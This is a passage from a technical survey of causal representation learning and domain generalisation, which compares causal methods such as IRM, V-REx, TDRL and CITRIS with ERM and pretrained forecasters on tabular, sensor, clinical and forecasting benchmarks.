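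Nastl and Hardt offer a simpler explanation. If environments differ only in how often each kind of case occurs, the same classifier is best in all of them, and good models on tabular data may already be close to it. This holds when the differences in frequency depend only on the features. If they depend on the target, the best prediction can change, as in the earlier example of arm swings in running and walking.

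### Stable non-causal features and unstable causes

Machlanski and colleagues reply that these datasets do not meet the conditions under which causal features should predict better. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the target changes between environments, for the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. Many features classed as causal had the largest changes, including race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulties with vision or memory for public health coverage. Many non-causal features had relations to the target that hardly changed. A model with access to these stable features would do better in a new environment.

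They conclude that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured variables disturb the relation. The second explanation is at least as likely. In causal theory, Y has a fixed distribution given all its direct causes together, but not necessarily given each one separately. Place of birth can affect income in every region, yet its association with income can differ between regions because different kinds of people move to different places.

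Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before choosing the causal features. Such a check would be legitimate if it used only the training environments, and ICP performs a version of it. Using the held-out environment would give the model information that nobody has before deployment.

When Nastl and Hardt shifted the target, the features and the confounders by varying amounts, using all features worked best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues also found, in their sign-flip simulation, that causal features can work better. The two sides agree about which shifts favor causal features, but disagree about how often those shifts occur.

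### Benchmarks that cannot reward causal features

Existing benchmarks may be unable to settle whether models should use every predictive feature. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with this pattern contains no harmful change in its spurious correlations, so it cannot penalise a model for using them. In their audit, most leading datasets had this problem.

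The accelerometer example shows the same pattern. The predictors below put increasing weight on S, and the entries are their squared errors. In the last column, one wearer in 20 has the device upside down and the rest have a gain of 1.

| Predictor | g = 1 (training) | g = 0.8 | g = −1 | 5% upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75C + 0.25S | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 0.69 |
| (C + S)/2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.5 | 0.65 |

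At a gain of 0.8, predictors with lower training error also have lower test error, and the benchmark favours the predictor that relies most on S. At −1, the order reverses. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) give theoretical support for this condition: a benchmark is a reliable test if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. In the example, the signal-to-noise ratio of S is 2g², and it has to fall to about a seventh of its training value before C alone beats (C + S)/2.

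The last column shows how an average can hide a reversal. The all-feature predictor looks best overall, but its error for the wearers with upside-down devices is seven times its training error. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that mixing different kinds of test example can produce the pattern in real benchmarks. The paper's method, OODSelect, searches for coherent groups of test examples where the pattern does not hold.

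These results explain why causal methods seldom win on benchmarks, but they do not show that the methods would win elsewhere. A dataset chosen because its spurious correlations reverse will almost automatically favour causal features. The audit can also be read as supporting the sceptics, because the datasets were meant to represent realistic shifts and most lacked harmful reversals. That is good evidence about ordinary differences between regions or groups of people, but weaker evidence about rare events. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build future benchmarks.

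Using a model can reverse a relationship it learned, and no earlier benchmark would contain that reversal. Nastl and Hardt cite a system built to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In the hospital records it learned from, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to send these patients home, the patients would have lost the care that kept them alive. Selecting causal features would not have prevented the error, since any doctor would list asthma as a cause, and the model would also have had to represent the treatment.

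### From tables to time series

Nastl and Hardt's results do not transfer directly to time series. The features they classify as strictly causal are mostly background facts such as age and sex, which predict little. In forecasting, the causes often include the target's own recent values, so a predictor that uses only causes has much more information about the target. In activity recognition, the signal is an effect of the target, so such a predictor has less.

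Raw signals have no column names to sort features by, so errors in recovering the latent variables would add to the harm from feature selection. Missing causes are probably at least as common in raw signals as in tables. A deployed sensor also keeps producing unlabelled inputs, so a model can easily compute the kind of summary statistics that helped in the simulation by Reddy and colleagues. RevIN already does something like this when it rescales each window.

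The shifts may also differ in size. A new firmware version or a device worn upside down can change a relation abruptly and completely, whereas the differences between two regions of the United States are usually smaller. The 16 tasks provide little evidence about how often such abrupt changes happen to sensors.

Nastl and Hardt mention one possible success for causal modelling that involves records over time. Researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 to predict deaths in later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its clinical information system, and models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models that used measurements grouped by experts, who combined every reading of the same bodily quantity, largely kept their accuracy. This supports learning variables that keep their meaning when the recording system changes, as causal representation learning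 tries to do. But the experts didn't separate causes of death from other predictors, so the result doesn't support discarding non-causal predictors.

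## Whether the recovered variables are the real ones

Methods such as TDRL and iCReN recover latent variables well in simulations, but the people who propose a method usually also write the simulation and build it to fit their assumptions. A fair test needs a physical system in which someone has set and recorded the hidden causes.

### A light tunnel with known causes

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarizers, several sensors and a camera. They controlled five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarizers. These inputs are the latent variables that a method has to recover from the images and sensor readings.

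The mixing function is simple by the standards of the field. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the LEDs, until the centre of the image is overexposed. The polarizers scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant. That factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections off the frames leave a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately. Different inputs therefore produce different images, and an ordinary supervised network can recover all five inputs from images it was not trained on.

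The tunnel is noisy, unlike most simulations. Its LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second to control their brightness, and the flickering interacts with the sensors in complicated ways. The relative strength of the noise at the camera depends on the polarizers. To see how much the noise matters, Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator that produces similar images from the same inputs.

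The experiment uses inputs drawn from distributions that match each method's assumptions about the latent variables, so it tests only the assumptions about mixing. Real causes might also break those about the latent variables.

### What three methods recovered

Contrastive CRL (Buchholz et al., 2023) assumes a linear structural causal model with Gaussian noise and needs an intervention on each latent variable. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments. It did fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where five training runs produced very different causal graphs.

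A multiview method compares two kinds of measurement and tries to recover the latent variables that affect both. It recovered the LED colours from the images and the sensors that respond only to the light source. It failed to recover the angle from the images and an angle sensor, even though the sensor's reading is almost a perfect copy of the angle. The part of the network that processes the sensor reading learned the angle, but the part that processes the images did not. The same architecture can extract the angles from images when it is trained on labels.

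CITRIS is the method for temporal data. The inputs changed from step to step according to a known process, and CITRIS received the record of intervention targets it requires. R² in the table measures how well the learned variables predict an input, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method and score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| CITRIS, average R² with the right input | 0.092 | 0.120 |
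| CITRIS, highest R² with a wrong input | 0.620 | 0.636 |

CITRIS did badly on both kinds of image. The variables it assigned to an input contained almost no information about that input, and some of them contained a good deal about a different input.

### Wrong assumptions or failed training

Gamella and colleagues distinguish two reasons a method might fail. The data may break its assumptions, or training may not find the solution that the theorem describes. They attribute Contrastive CRL's failure to broken assumptions, since its implementation expects noise-free mixing and it works once the noise is removed. The other two methods fail even without noise, so the cause is unclear. Gamella and colleagues had searched many hyperparameter settings, reproduced the original synthetic experiments and asked the developers of the first two methods for help. They found that preprocessing and network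 design drastically affected some of the results.

The test put CITRIS at a slight disadvantage. Its developers chose their final model using extra data in which the latent variables were known. Gamella and colleagues skipped this step because a practitioner would not have such data. That is a fair way to test usefulness, but poor model selection may explain part of the failure. Gamella and colleagues also did not test TDRL, IDOL or iCReN. In the published abstract, they wrote that the methods "all fail to recover the underlying causal factors". A corrected version says that the methods fail to do so consistently, which is more accurate given the success with the LED colours.

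No published method appears to have done better on these data since. Later papers that use the tunnel mostly start from the measured variables. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) reports successfully identifying the causes of a light sensor's reading from a list of candidates. Even with the candidates given, FAIR, a neural method that selects variables with a Gumbel procedure as COGS does, found none of the causes. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset to predict how the red light affects a sensor, again with the light settings given.

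### Simulated video with known causes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests five temporal methods on realistic simulated video, without adjusting the data to suit any of them. The table shows the MCC for a scene with a falling object and one with a working robot.

| Method | Falling object | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| IDOL | 0.253 | 0.250 |
| CaRiNG | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| TDRL | 0.200 | 0.244 |
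| iVAE | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| TCL | 0.172 | 0.216 |

TDRL and IDOL both scored above 0.9 on most of their developers' own simulations. Unmet assumptions partly explain why scores drop outside those simulations. In a separate test on still images, Chen and colleagues found that a method that relies on differences between environments had a clearly higher MCC when it was given as many environments as its theorem requires. Wrong environment labels hurt it more than too few environments did, which is a worry for methods like COGS that have to guess the labels.

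The training task matters too. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the robot video, which has 57 latent variables. They kept TDRL's causal constraint fixed and changed only what the network had to predict. Here R² measures how well the learned variables together predict the true ones.

| Training task | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
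| Contrastive | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Reconstruction (standard TDRL) | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Next frame | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.72 |

With the standard task, the network's learned variables contain most of the information about the true variables, but that information is spread across them rather than separated by true variable.

### High scores for poor recovery

A model can also get a high MCC without separating the true variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove that the MCC of a blended representation approaches 1 as the true variables become more strongly correlated. Suppose a model learns 0.8Z₁ + 0.6Z₂ and 0.6Z₁ + 0.8Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ each have variance 1. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, the MCC is 0.80. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC is 0.98, although the blend is the same. This matters especially for causal models because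 causes and effects are usually correlated.

The score can also be high when variables are missing. A representation that contains one of ten true variables and nothing else scores 1 if the calculation averages only over matched pairs. In small samples, even random numbers can score well. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the representation had half as many dimensions as samples. The simulations in earlier sections are far too large for this to matter. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different score, T-MEX, which tests whether each learned variable measures only the latent variable it is supposed to measure.

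### Which assumptions the data can check

Without known latent variables, a user can at best check a method's assumptions. Sufficient variation between regimes is one assumption that has observable consequences, because the log-odds of a regime classifier are the same for any choice of latent variables. In the earlier case, the variances of two noise variables, e₁ and e₂, rise together from 1 to 4. If both variances reach 9 in a third regime, the log-odds of the second and third regimes against the first are 0.375(e₁² + e₂²) and 0.444(e₁² + e₂²), apart from constants. Plotted against each other, these log-odds form a straight line, so the third regime doesn't help separate the variables. If only the variance of e₁ changes in the second regime and only that of e₂ in the third, the points spread over an area.

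This check requires the number of latent variables, which is usually unknown. It is also harder for TDRL and IDOL because their conditions must hold at every value of the latent variables.

One can also test the independence of the noise, up to a point, by computing the noise terms from the learned variables and applying a general test of independence. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, use a kernel-based measure that is zero only when two variables are independent. To test whether two variables are independent given a third, they regress both on the third and compare the residuals, which is valid if the noise is additive.

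Such a test can reject a representation but cannot confirm one. In the wrist example, the blends A and B of effort and strap looseness pass it within a single season. If there is a hidden common cause, the test can even favour the wrong answer. Suppose the noise terms of effort and looseness are both Gaussian with variance 1, and something unrecorded gives them a correlation of 0.5. Their sum and difference are then independent, so the test would reject the true variables and accept the blends. Passing the test is therefore no evidence against a hidden cause. Yamada and colleagues, like most others in this field, assume that there is none.

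Invertible mixing is just as hard to verify. If the light tunnel had no halo, turning both polarizers by 10 degrees would leave the image unchanged. The images would look like an invertible function of four variables, the three colours and the difference between the polarizer angles, and no one could tell from them that there was a fifth. Gamella and colleagues could check whether the mixing was invertible only because they knew the inputs.

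If the latent variables in a time series depend only on their values at the previous step, and each observation reveals them completely, then older observations can't improve a forecast based on the latest one. If they do improve it, the latest observation may be missing something, but longer lags or noisy sensors would have the same effect.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the assumptions must all hold at the same time. Each may be reasonable in some setting, but a continuously running system can easily violate several at once. For example, the samples are not independent, interventions affect more than one variable, and nobody knows how many variables there are.

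### Why a good forecast is weak evidence

Real data rarely come with known latent variables to compare against, so many papers report forecasting accuracy instead. But any invertible mixture of the true variables carries the same information as they do, so a flexible enough forecaster can predict equally well from either. Li and colleagues make this argument about predicting video frames when the latent variables affect one another within the same time step.

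A good forecast shows that a representation has kept the useful information, which is a much weaker property than representing each cause with a separate variable. This could explain why iCReN had a large lead over the β-VAE in recovering the true variables in simulations but only a 2% lead in weather forecasting.

### Why recovery does not guarantee generalisation

Suppose a model has recovered effort, c, perfectly by the usual standard, which allows any invertible transformation. The learned variable is c³, and the target equals c. In training, effort ranges from 0 to 1, and the predictor learns the cube root on that range. A new wearer has an effort of 2, so the learned variable is 8. If the predictor continues in a straight line from the edge of the training range, where its slope is 1/3, it predicts 1 + 7/3 ≈ 3.3 instead of 2. This error occurs even though the rank-based MCC is 1 and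 the target's mechanism has not changed, because the training data don't determine what the predictor does outside the training range.

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study what would determine it. An action A affects latent variables Z, which affect an outcome Y:

Z := MA + V

Y := ℓ(Z) + U

M is an unknown matrix, ℓ an unknown function, and V and U are noise. Two such models can provably agree on the average outcome of every action in the training data and still disagree about new actions, so regressing Y on A is not enough. The proposed solution relies on V being able to take any value. Suppose A is treadmill speed, Z is effort and Y is heart rate, and training covers speeds up to 10 km/h. Some people find 10 km/h as hard as most people find 14, so the data already contain a few examples of the effort that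 14 km/h usually takes. If effort at a given speed varied little between people, there would be no such examples, and recovering effort perfectly would not help predict heart rate at 14 km/h.

Recovering the variables also doesn't determine which ones to use for prediction. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a new group of patients. Even someone who knows the full causal graph may not know whether the mechanism behind a symptom differs in that group. If it doesn't, leaving the symptom out wastes information. Labelled examples from the new group can show whether to include it, but the number needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidate models. When that difference is too small for the available sample, no algorithm can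 reliably exploit it.

### Why a blend can be good enough

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that they only need to recover the latent variables up to an affine transformation, in which each learned variable is a weighted sum of the true ones plus a constant. They do not need to separate the variables. Suppose the target is C₁ + 3C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are both causes, and a model has learned A = (C₁ + C₂)/√2 and B = (C₁ − C₂)/√2. The target then equals (4A − 2B)/√2, so a linear predictor on A and B makes the same predictions as one on C₁ and C₂ in every environment, even though the MCC is only 0.71 if the causes are independent with equal variance.

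The theorems behind TDRL and iCReN separate the variables, which a linear predictor does not need to extrapolate. They are still too weak for extrapolation, because they allow each variable to be transformed nonlinearly, as in the c³ example.

Blending a cause with a spurious variable is more serious, though how much it matters depends on the next step. If A and B mix effort with strap looseness, a mask that keeps or drops whole columns, like the one in COGS, can't remove strap looseness without also removing effort. A method that learns weights could still use A + B, in which strap looseness cancels out. Recovering the causes as a group, free of everything else, would be enough. Acartürk and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the group of variables that interventions affect, under weaker assumptions than separating each variable requires. Their method still retained much of the information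 about the group in a simulated robot task that violated several of these weaker assumptions.

Few experiments measure both recovery and out-of-distribution error for the same model. Saengkyongam and colleagues do so on synthetic data, where their method can predict the effects of unseen actions. Researchers could run a physical version of that test in the light tunnel, because they could leave a range of brightness levels out of training and still know the true inputs at test time.

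## Causal models against non-causal baselines on time-series data

Many more experiments measure only how well a model predicts in a new environment. If a causal method works as intended, it should beat ERM there. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same networks, the same amount of tuning and the same model selection rule. This rule specifies which data to use when choosing the final model and its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the weight of a penalty).

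### DomainBed and the strength of plain training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran the first large comparison of this kind, on images. Both had co-written the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to favour ERM. They used their testbed, DomainBed, to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets, holding out one environment at a time. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and held-out environment, then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

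On four standard datasets, their ERM beat the best earlier published results by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, partly because of data augmentation and, on some datasets, a larger network than most earlier papers had used. When every algorithm had the same advantages, none did considerably better than ERM, so some of the gains that earlier papers credited to special algorithms may have come from comparing them with weak baselines.

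DomainBed includes three model selection rules:

- **Training-environment validation** holds back part of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains a model without each training environment in turn, averages the accuracies on the omitted ones, and retrains the best setting on everything.
- **Test-environment validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle, because nobody has such data before deployment.

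"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that an algorithm without a rule for model selection is incomplete. The rule matters a great deal for IRM and V-REx because they become ERM as their penalty weight approaches zero. The choice of weight therefore determines whether the model uses the invariance principle at all.

### WOODS: the same exercise on time series

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues applied the DomainBed procedure to the ten WOODS datasets, again with 20 random settings and three repeats. Five of the seven real datasets have source environments. Their tasks are to recognise sleep stages on a new recording machine or in a new age group, imagined movements in another research group's brain recordings, sign language from a new signer, and physical activities on a new device. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In all but the last column, models were chosen using the training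 environments. The last column uses the setting with the highest test-environment accuracy, measured at the checkpoint where each run did best on the training environments.

| Method | Machine | Age group | Research group | Signer | Device | Average | Average, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.8 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 53.4 | 84.4 | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| IRM | 58.7 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 82.9 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
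| V-REx | 48.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 | 46.8 | 83.2 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Group DRO | 62.0 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 46.3 | 84.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| IB-ERM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 64.4 | 57.3 | 83.5 | 67.6 | 69.2 |

IRM and V-REx did worse than ERM on all five datasets. V-REx trailed ERM most on the two sleep datasets, by 14 and 11 points. This may be because V-REx is sensitive to unequal noise, and some machines and age groups may give noisier recordings. ERM stays ahead of both methods in the last column, so poor model selection does not explain these losses.

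IB-ERM, the best method on average, adds a penalty to ERM that limits how much information the features carry. It beats ERM by only 1.2 points, and three of the six WOODS authors had helped develop IB-ERM.

The other two real datasets have period environments. On the electricity data, V-REx had a root-mean-square error of 415, against 397 for ERM and 394 for IB-ERM. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues did not run IRM there because it would have needed major changes for forecasting. The last dataset, on recognising emotions in conversation, is the only real one where the causal penalties sometimes scored higher than ERM. V-REx reached 59.4% and ERM 57.7%, but the standard errors were 1.4 and 1.9 points, so this is not much evidence.

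### Why the selection rule decides the result when a cue reverses

The three synthetic WOODS datasets are meant to favour causal methods. In one, each signal combines a low and a high frequency. The high frequency agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The low frequency agrees 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% in the test environment. The other two datasets use videos of coloured digits, with colour as the misleading cue. The table gives average accuracy over all three.

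| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 23.7 |
| IRM | 10.1 | 54.1 |
| V-REx | 10.0 | 54.7 |

The first column follows from simple arithmetic. On validation data from the training environments, a model that relies on the low frequency is right 85% of the time, and one that relies on the high frequency is right 75% of the time. Anyone who selects on those data will choose the low-frequency model, which scores 10% in the test environment. IRM and V-REx produce such a model whenever the search includes a weak penalty. A strong penalty may well produce the better model, but that model would be rejected for its lower validation accuracy.

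Leave-one-environment-out validation would not help here. The low-frequency model would score 90% on one held-out environment and 80% on the other, so its average would still be 85%. Validation can expose the cue only if the data come from an environment where the cue is less than 75% reliable.

The scores in the second column are also weaker than they look, because guessing would score 50%. On the frequency data, where the highest possible score was 75%, IRM reached 58.8% and V-REx 63.7%. On the digit videos, both scored between 49% and 53%. They had probably stopped relying on colour without learning much about the digits.

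Selecting a model on the test environment also requires labels from it. A few would be enough for a reversal this large, because out of ten labelled windows the low-frequency model should get about one right and the high-frequency model seven or eight. But someone with those labels could do better by reversing the low-frequency model's answers, which would then be right 90% of the time. Choosing a causal model is therefore hardest when the case for using one is strongest, which is when no labels from the new environment are available.

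### Predicting death in intensive care

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021) tested a more realistic selection rule. Its time-series task is to predict in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data cover 30,680 patients, with regions of the United States as environments. Models were trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on the South. Patients with no recorded region formed a separate validation environment. For each of eight methods, the study tried ten random settings and repeated the whole search five times.

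The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a patient who dies above one who survives. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the unmodified data, ERM scored 0.879 in the South, higher than the 0.852 scored by a model trained on southern patients. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not out of distribution, so these data could not show any benefit from causal methods. Strengthening the invariance penalties made predictions worse.

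They then added a misleading feature, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for some patients. The copy was wrong 90% of the time in the South and half the time in the validation environment, so it carried no information in the latter. The table gives AUROC in the South for three average error rates of the copy in training.

| Copy wrong in training | Rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
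| 10% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.349 |
| 10% | Validation environment | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.612 |
| 30% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.702 |
| 30% | Validation environment | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.716 |
| 50% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.871 |
| 50% | Validation environment | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.845 |

When the copy was most reliable in training, changing the selection rule raised ERM's score by 0.37, while switching from ERM to IRM raised the score by 0.04 or 0.06, depending on the rule. The best of these results, 0.733, is far below the score of about 0.87 that ERM reaches without the misleading feature.

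In a second test, the team shifted patients' recorded weight by an amount that depended on the outcome, and reversed the direction of the shift in the South. With model selection on the training regions, IRM and V-REx stayed within 0.02 of ERM in all four versions of the test. In a third test, the team sampled patients so that the link between sex and death differed between regions, and no method consistently did significantly better than ERM.

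The validation environment worked well because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately weakened the misleading feature in it. A hospital group could copy this approach only if one of its sites happened to differ in the right way, and it would have to keep that site out of training, where it might have helped more. In the accelerometer example, ERM stopped using the reading on its own once the training data included enough wearers with upside-down devices.

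### Forecasting where people walk

Causal methods have done better at predicting the paths of pedestrians. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (a different group from the one behind FOIL), used recordings from five public places. The model sees 3.2 seconds of movement and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. To create a spurious feature, they added an input that represents the noise level of the observations:

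σ_t = α · (γ_t + 1)

Here γ_t is the squared change in a person's velocity between time t and eight steps later, so the input contains information about the future path. The factor α, which sets the strength of this signal, was 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the four training locations and between 1 and 64 in the fifth location, which was used for testing.

The invariant method adds an IRM-style gradient penalty to the same network. All methods did well at training strengths. At α = 64, ERM's average error rose to 3.0, about three times its usual level, and the error of a method based on counterfactuals reached about 2.5. The invariant method's error rose far less, especially with a heavy penalty.

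The test suits the invariance principle unusually well because it has one spurious feature, whose strength clearly differs across four environments. A simple check on the range of the inputs would also detect the shift without a causal model. Because γ_t is never negative, the added input is always at least 64 in the hardest test, whereas someone walking in a straight line during training would produce a value of at most 8.

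Liu and colleagues also tested on the original recordings, holding out a different place. The invariant method's average error was 0.457, 15% lower than ERM's 0.536. This is one of the better results for an invariance penalty on real time series, but it comes from a single held-out place, and the method's developers ran the test.

The invariance penalty did not help when walking styles changed. In simulated crowds, people kept a distance of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres from each other in training and 0.6 metres in the test. ERM had an error of 0.192 and the invariant model 0.191. Adding a second encoder for walking style cut the error to 0.107 with the penalty and 0.112 without it, so most of the gain came from the encoder. The encoder receives longer observations of people in the same environment, so it has information that ERM lacks. This supports the sceptics' view that information about the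 current environment can help more than invariance.

*Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) divides the latent variables of its model, GCRL, in a similar way. Z represents what all places share, such as physical laws, and S represents what differs, such as walking style. Both affect past and future movement, so they confound the relation between the two. GCRL is meant to remove this confounding by predicting the effect of an intervention on the past path, which means averaging over Z and S without using that path to infer them.

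The trained model, however, infers Z and S from the past path and averages over the inferred values. If those inferences are accurate, the result is the ordinary P(Y | X), the same quantity a standard forecaster estimates. That is the right quantity for forecasting, since nobody intervenes on the past path, but any advantage must then come from how the model divides its latent variables. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues report that GCRL substantially outperforms earlier motion-forecasting models out of distribution, on both synthetic and real data.

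### Independent benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks with more methods and networks have not changed the overall result. *HAROOD* compares 16 methods on six sensor datasets with two kinds of network, and no method is best throughout. For users unsure what to choose, it suggests CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features between environments, or Fish and Fishr, which use training gradients. Choosing models by their performance on the test environment again gave notably better results.

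The largest study so far is *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026). They did 410,400 training runs, covering four networks, 13 training objectives, five ways of setting the initial weights and four versions of each network's design. They tested the models on an unseen dataset and, separately, with the phone in an unseen position on the body. They ran each setting with three seeds and used the training environments for all selection.

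No objective was significantly better than ERM in either test. V-REx was the least reliable when poorly tuned. Averaged over every hyperparameter setting, its accuracy was 7.0 points below ERM's on unseen datasets and 1.0 point below for unseen positions. This average includes bad settings, so it measures the risk of using V-REx rather than its best performance.

Changing the network helped more. A module called DDG, which adjusts the network's filters to each input, raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.4 points. Combining it with ERM++, an improved version of ERM, gave the best result on those datasets, 70.5%, which is 2.9 points above plain ERM. On unseen positions, V-REx combined with DDG and unsupervised pretraining came second, at 51.8%, 4.2 points above plain ERM. The same combination with ERM in place of V-REx is not in the top ten, so the V-REx penalty may have helped a little.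 But Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by test accuracy, and the top few of so many will look better than they really are.

To measure how much accuracy the usual selection rule loses, they also saved the model every 100 steps of each run and compared the one chosen on the training environments with the one that did best on the test environment. For the leading three-part combinations, the rule kept only 53% of the possible gain on unseen datasets and 26% for unseen positions. These figures somewhat exaggerate the loss, since the best of 100 saved models did well partly by luck. Even so, the possible gain for unseen positions was 7.6 points, larger than the gain from any single objective.

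Results on sleep data are similar. *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration*, a 2026 paper that proposes a different method, includes a comparison over five runs. On held-out environments, its baseline reached 73.5%, IRM 70.9%, and MMD, which matches feature distributions, 75.0%. IRM also scored four to five points below ERM on the two sleep datasets in WOODS.

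These results agree with what Nastl and Hardt found for tabular data, but they cover only part of the causal approach. WOODS, the clinical benchmark and Napoli and Borin's study test penalties on a predictor, but none tests a method that first recovers latent causal variables, as TDRL and iCReN do.

### Pretrained forecasters as the new baseline

The non-causal baseline has also become stronger. Large pretrained models for time series did not exist when WOODS appeared in 2022, but there are now several, including Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Each is a single network that is trained on a huge collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further fitting (zero-shot forecasting). In effect, this is ERM with an enormous number of environments. Wu and colleagues list such models alongside invariance methods as ways to cope with distribution shift.

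Published scores for time series foundation models are hard to interpret because the test data may overlap with the training data. *TSFMAudit* (2026) notes that many benchmarks reuse public datasets, and that inconsistent names and versions make overlaps difficult to find. It is unclear how much this inflates the scores. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), researchers have shown a significant effect only in isolated cases. The paper recommends testing on periods after the training data end.

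*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) does this with forecasts that start on 1 January 2026, after every pretrained model in the study was released. It compares six pretrained forecasters with four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. The score is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecast error by the average error of a simple seasonal forecast on the earlier data, so lower is better. The table gives the best score in each category.

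| Data | Classical | Trained on the dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

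Pretrained models ranked first on the first five datasets. A classical method called Theta ranked first on electricity, and the methods were indistinguishable on exchange rates. The pretrained models beat the best classical method by about 12% on weather and 13% on air quality, but they beat the best model trained on those data by only 5% and 1%.

Their largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which also make up most of TimesFM's training data. To check whether this was a coincidence, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the pretrained models with one another on the same series. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places above the Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places above them elsewhere. The effect is modest and does not prove that the training data caused it, but it suggests that a test on a later period can still favour a model trained heavily on data from the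 same source.

The shift between periods may also be small, since the weather in 2026 follows much the same daily cycle as before. The study therefore shows that pretrained models often perform well under ordinary change over time, but not how they perform when a spurious relation reverses.

Non-causal models could in principle respond to a shift better than a causal model. In the accelerometer example, a window that contained past values of both the reading S and the target Y would show that the device was upside down. A model trained on both orientations could then switch to (C − S)/2, which has half the error of the causal predictor C. This works only if the window includes recent values of the target, as it usually does in forecasting but not in activity recognition.

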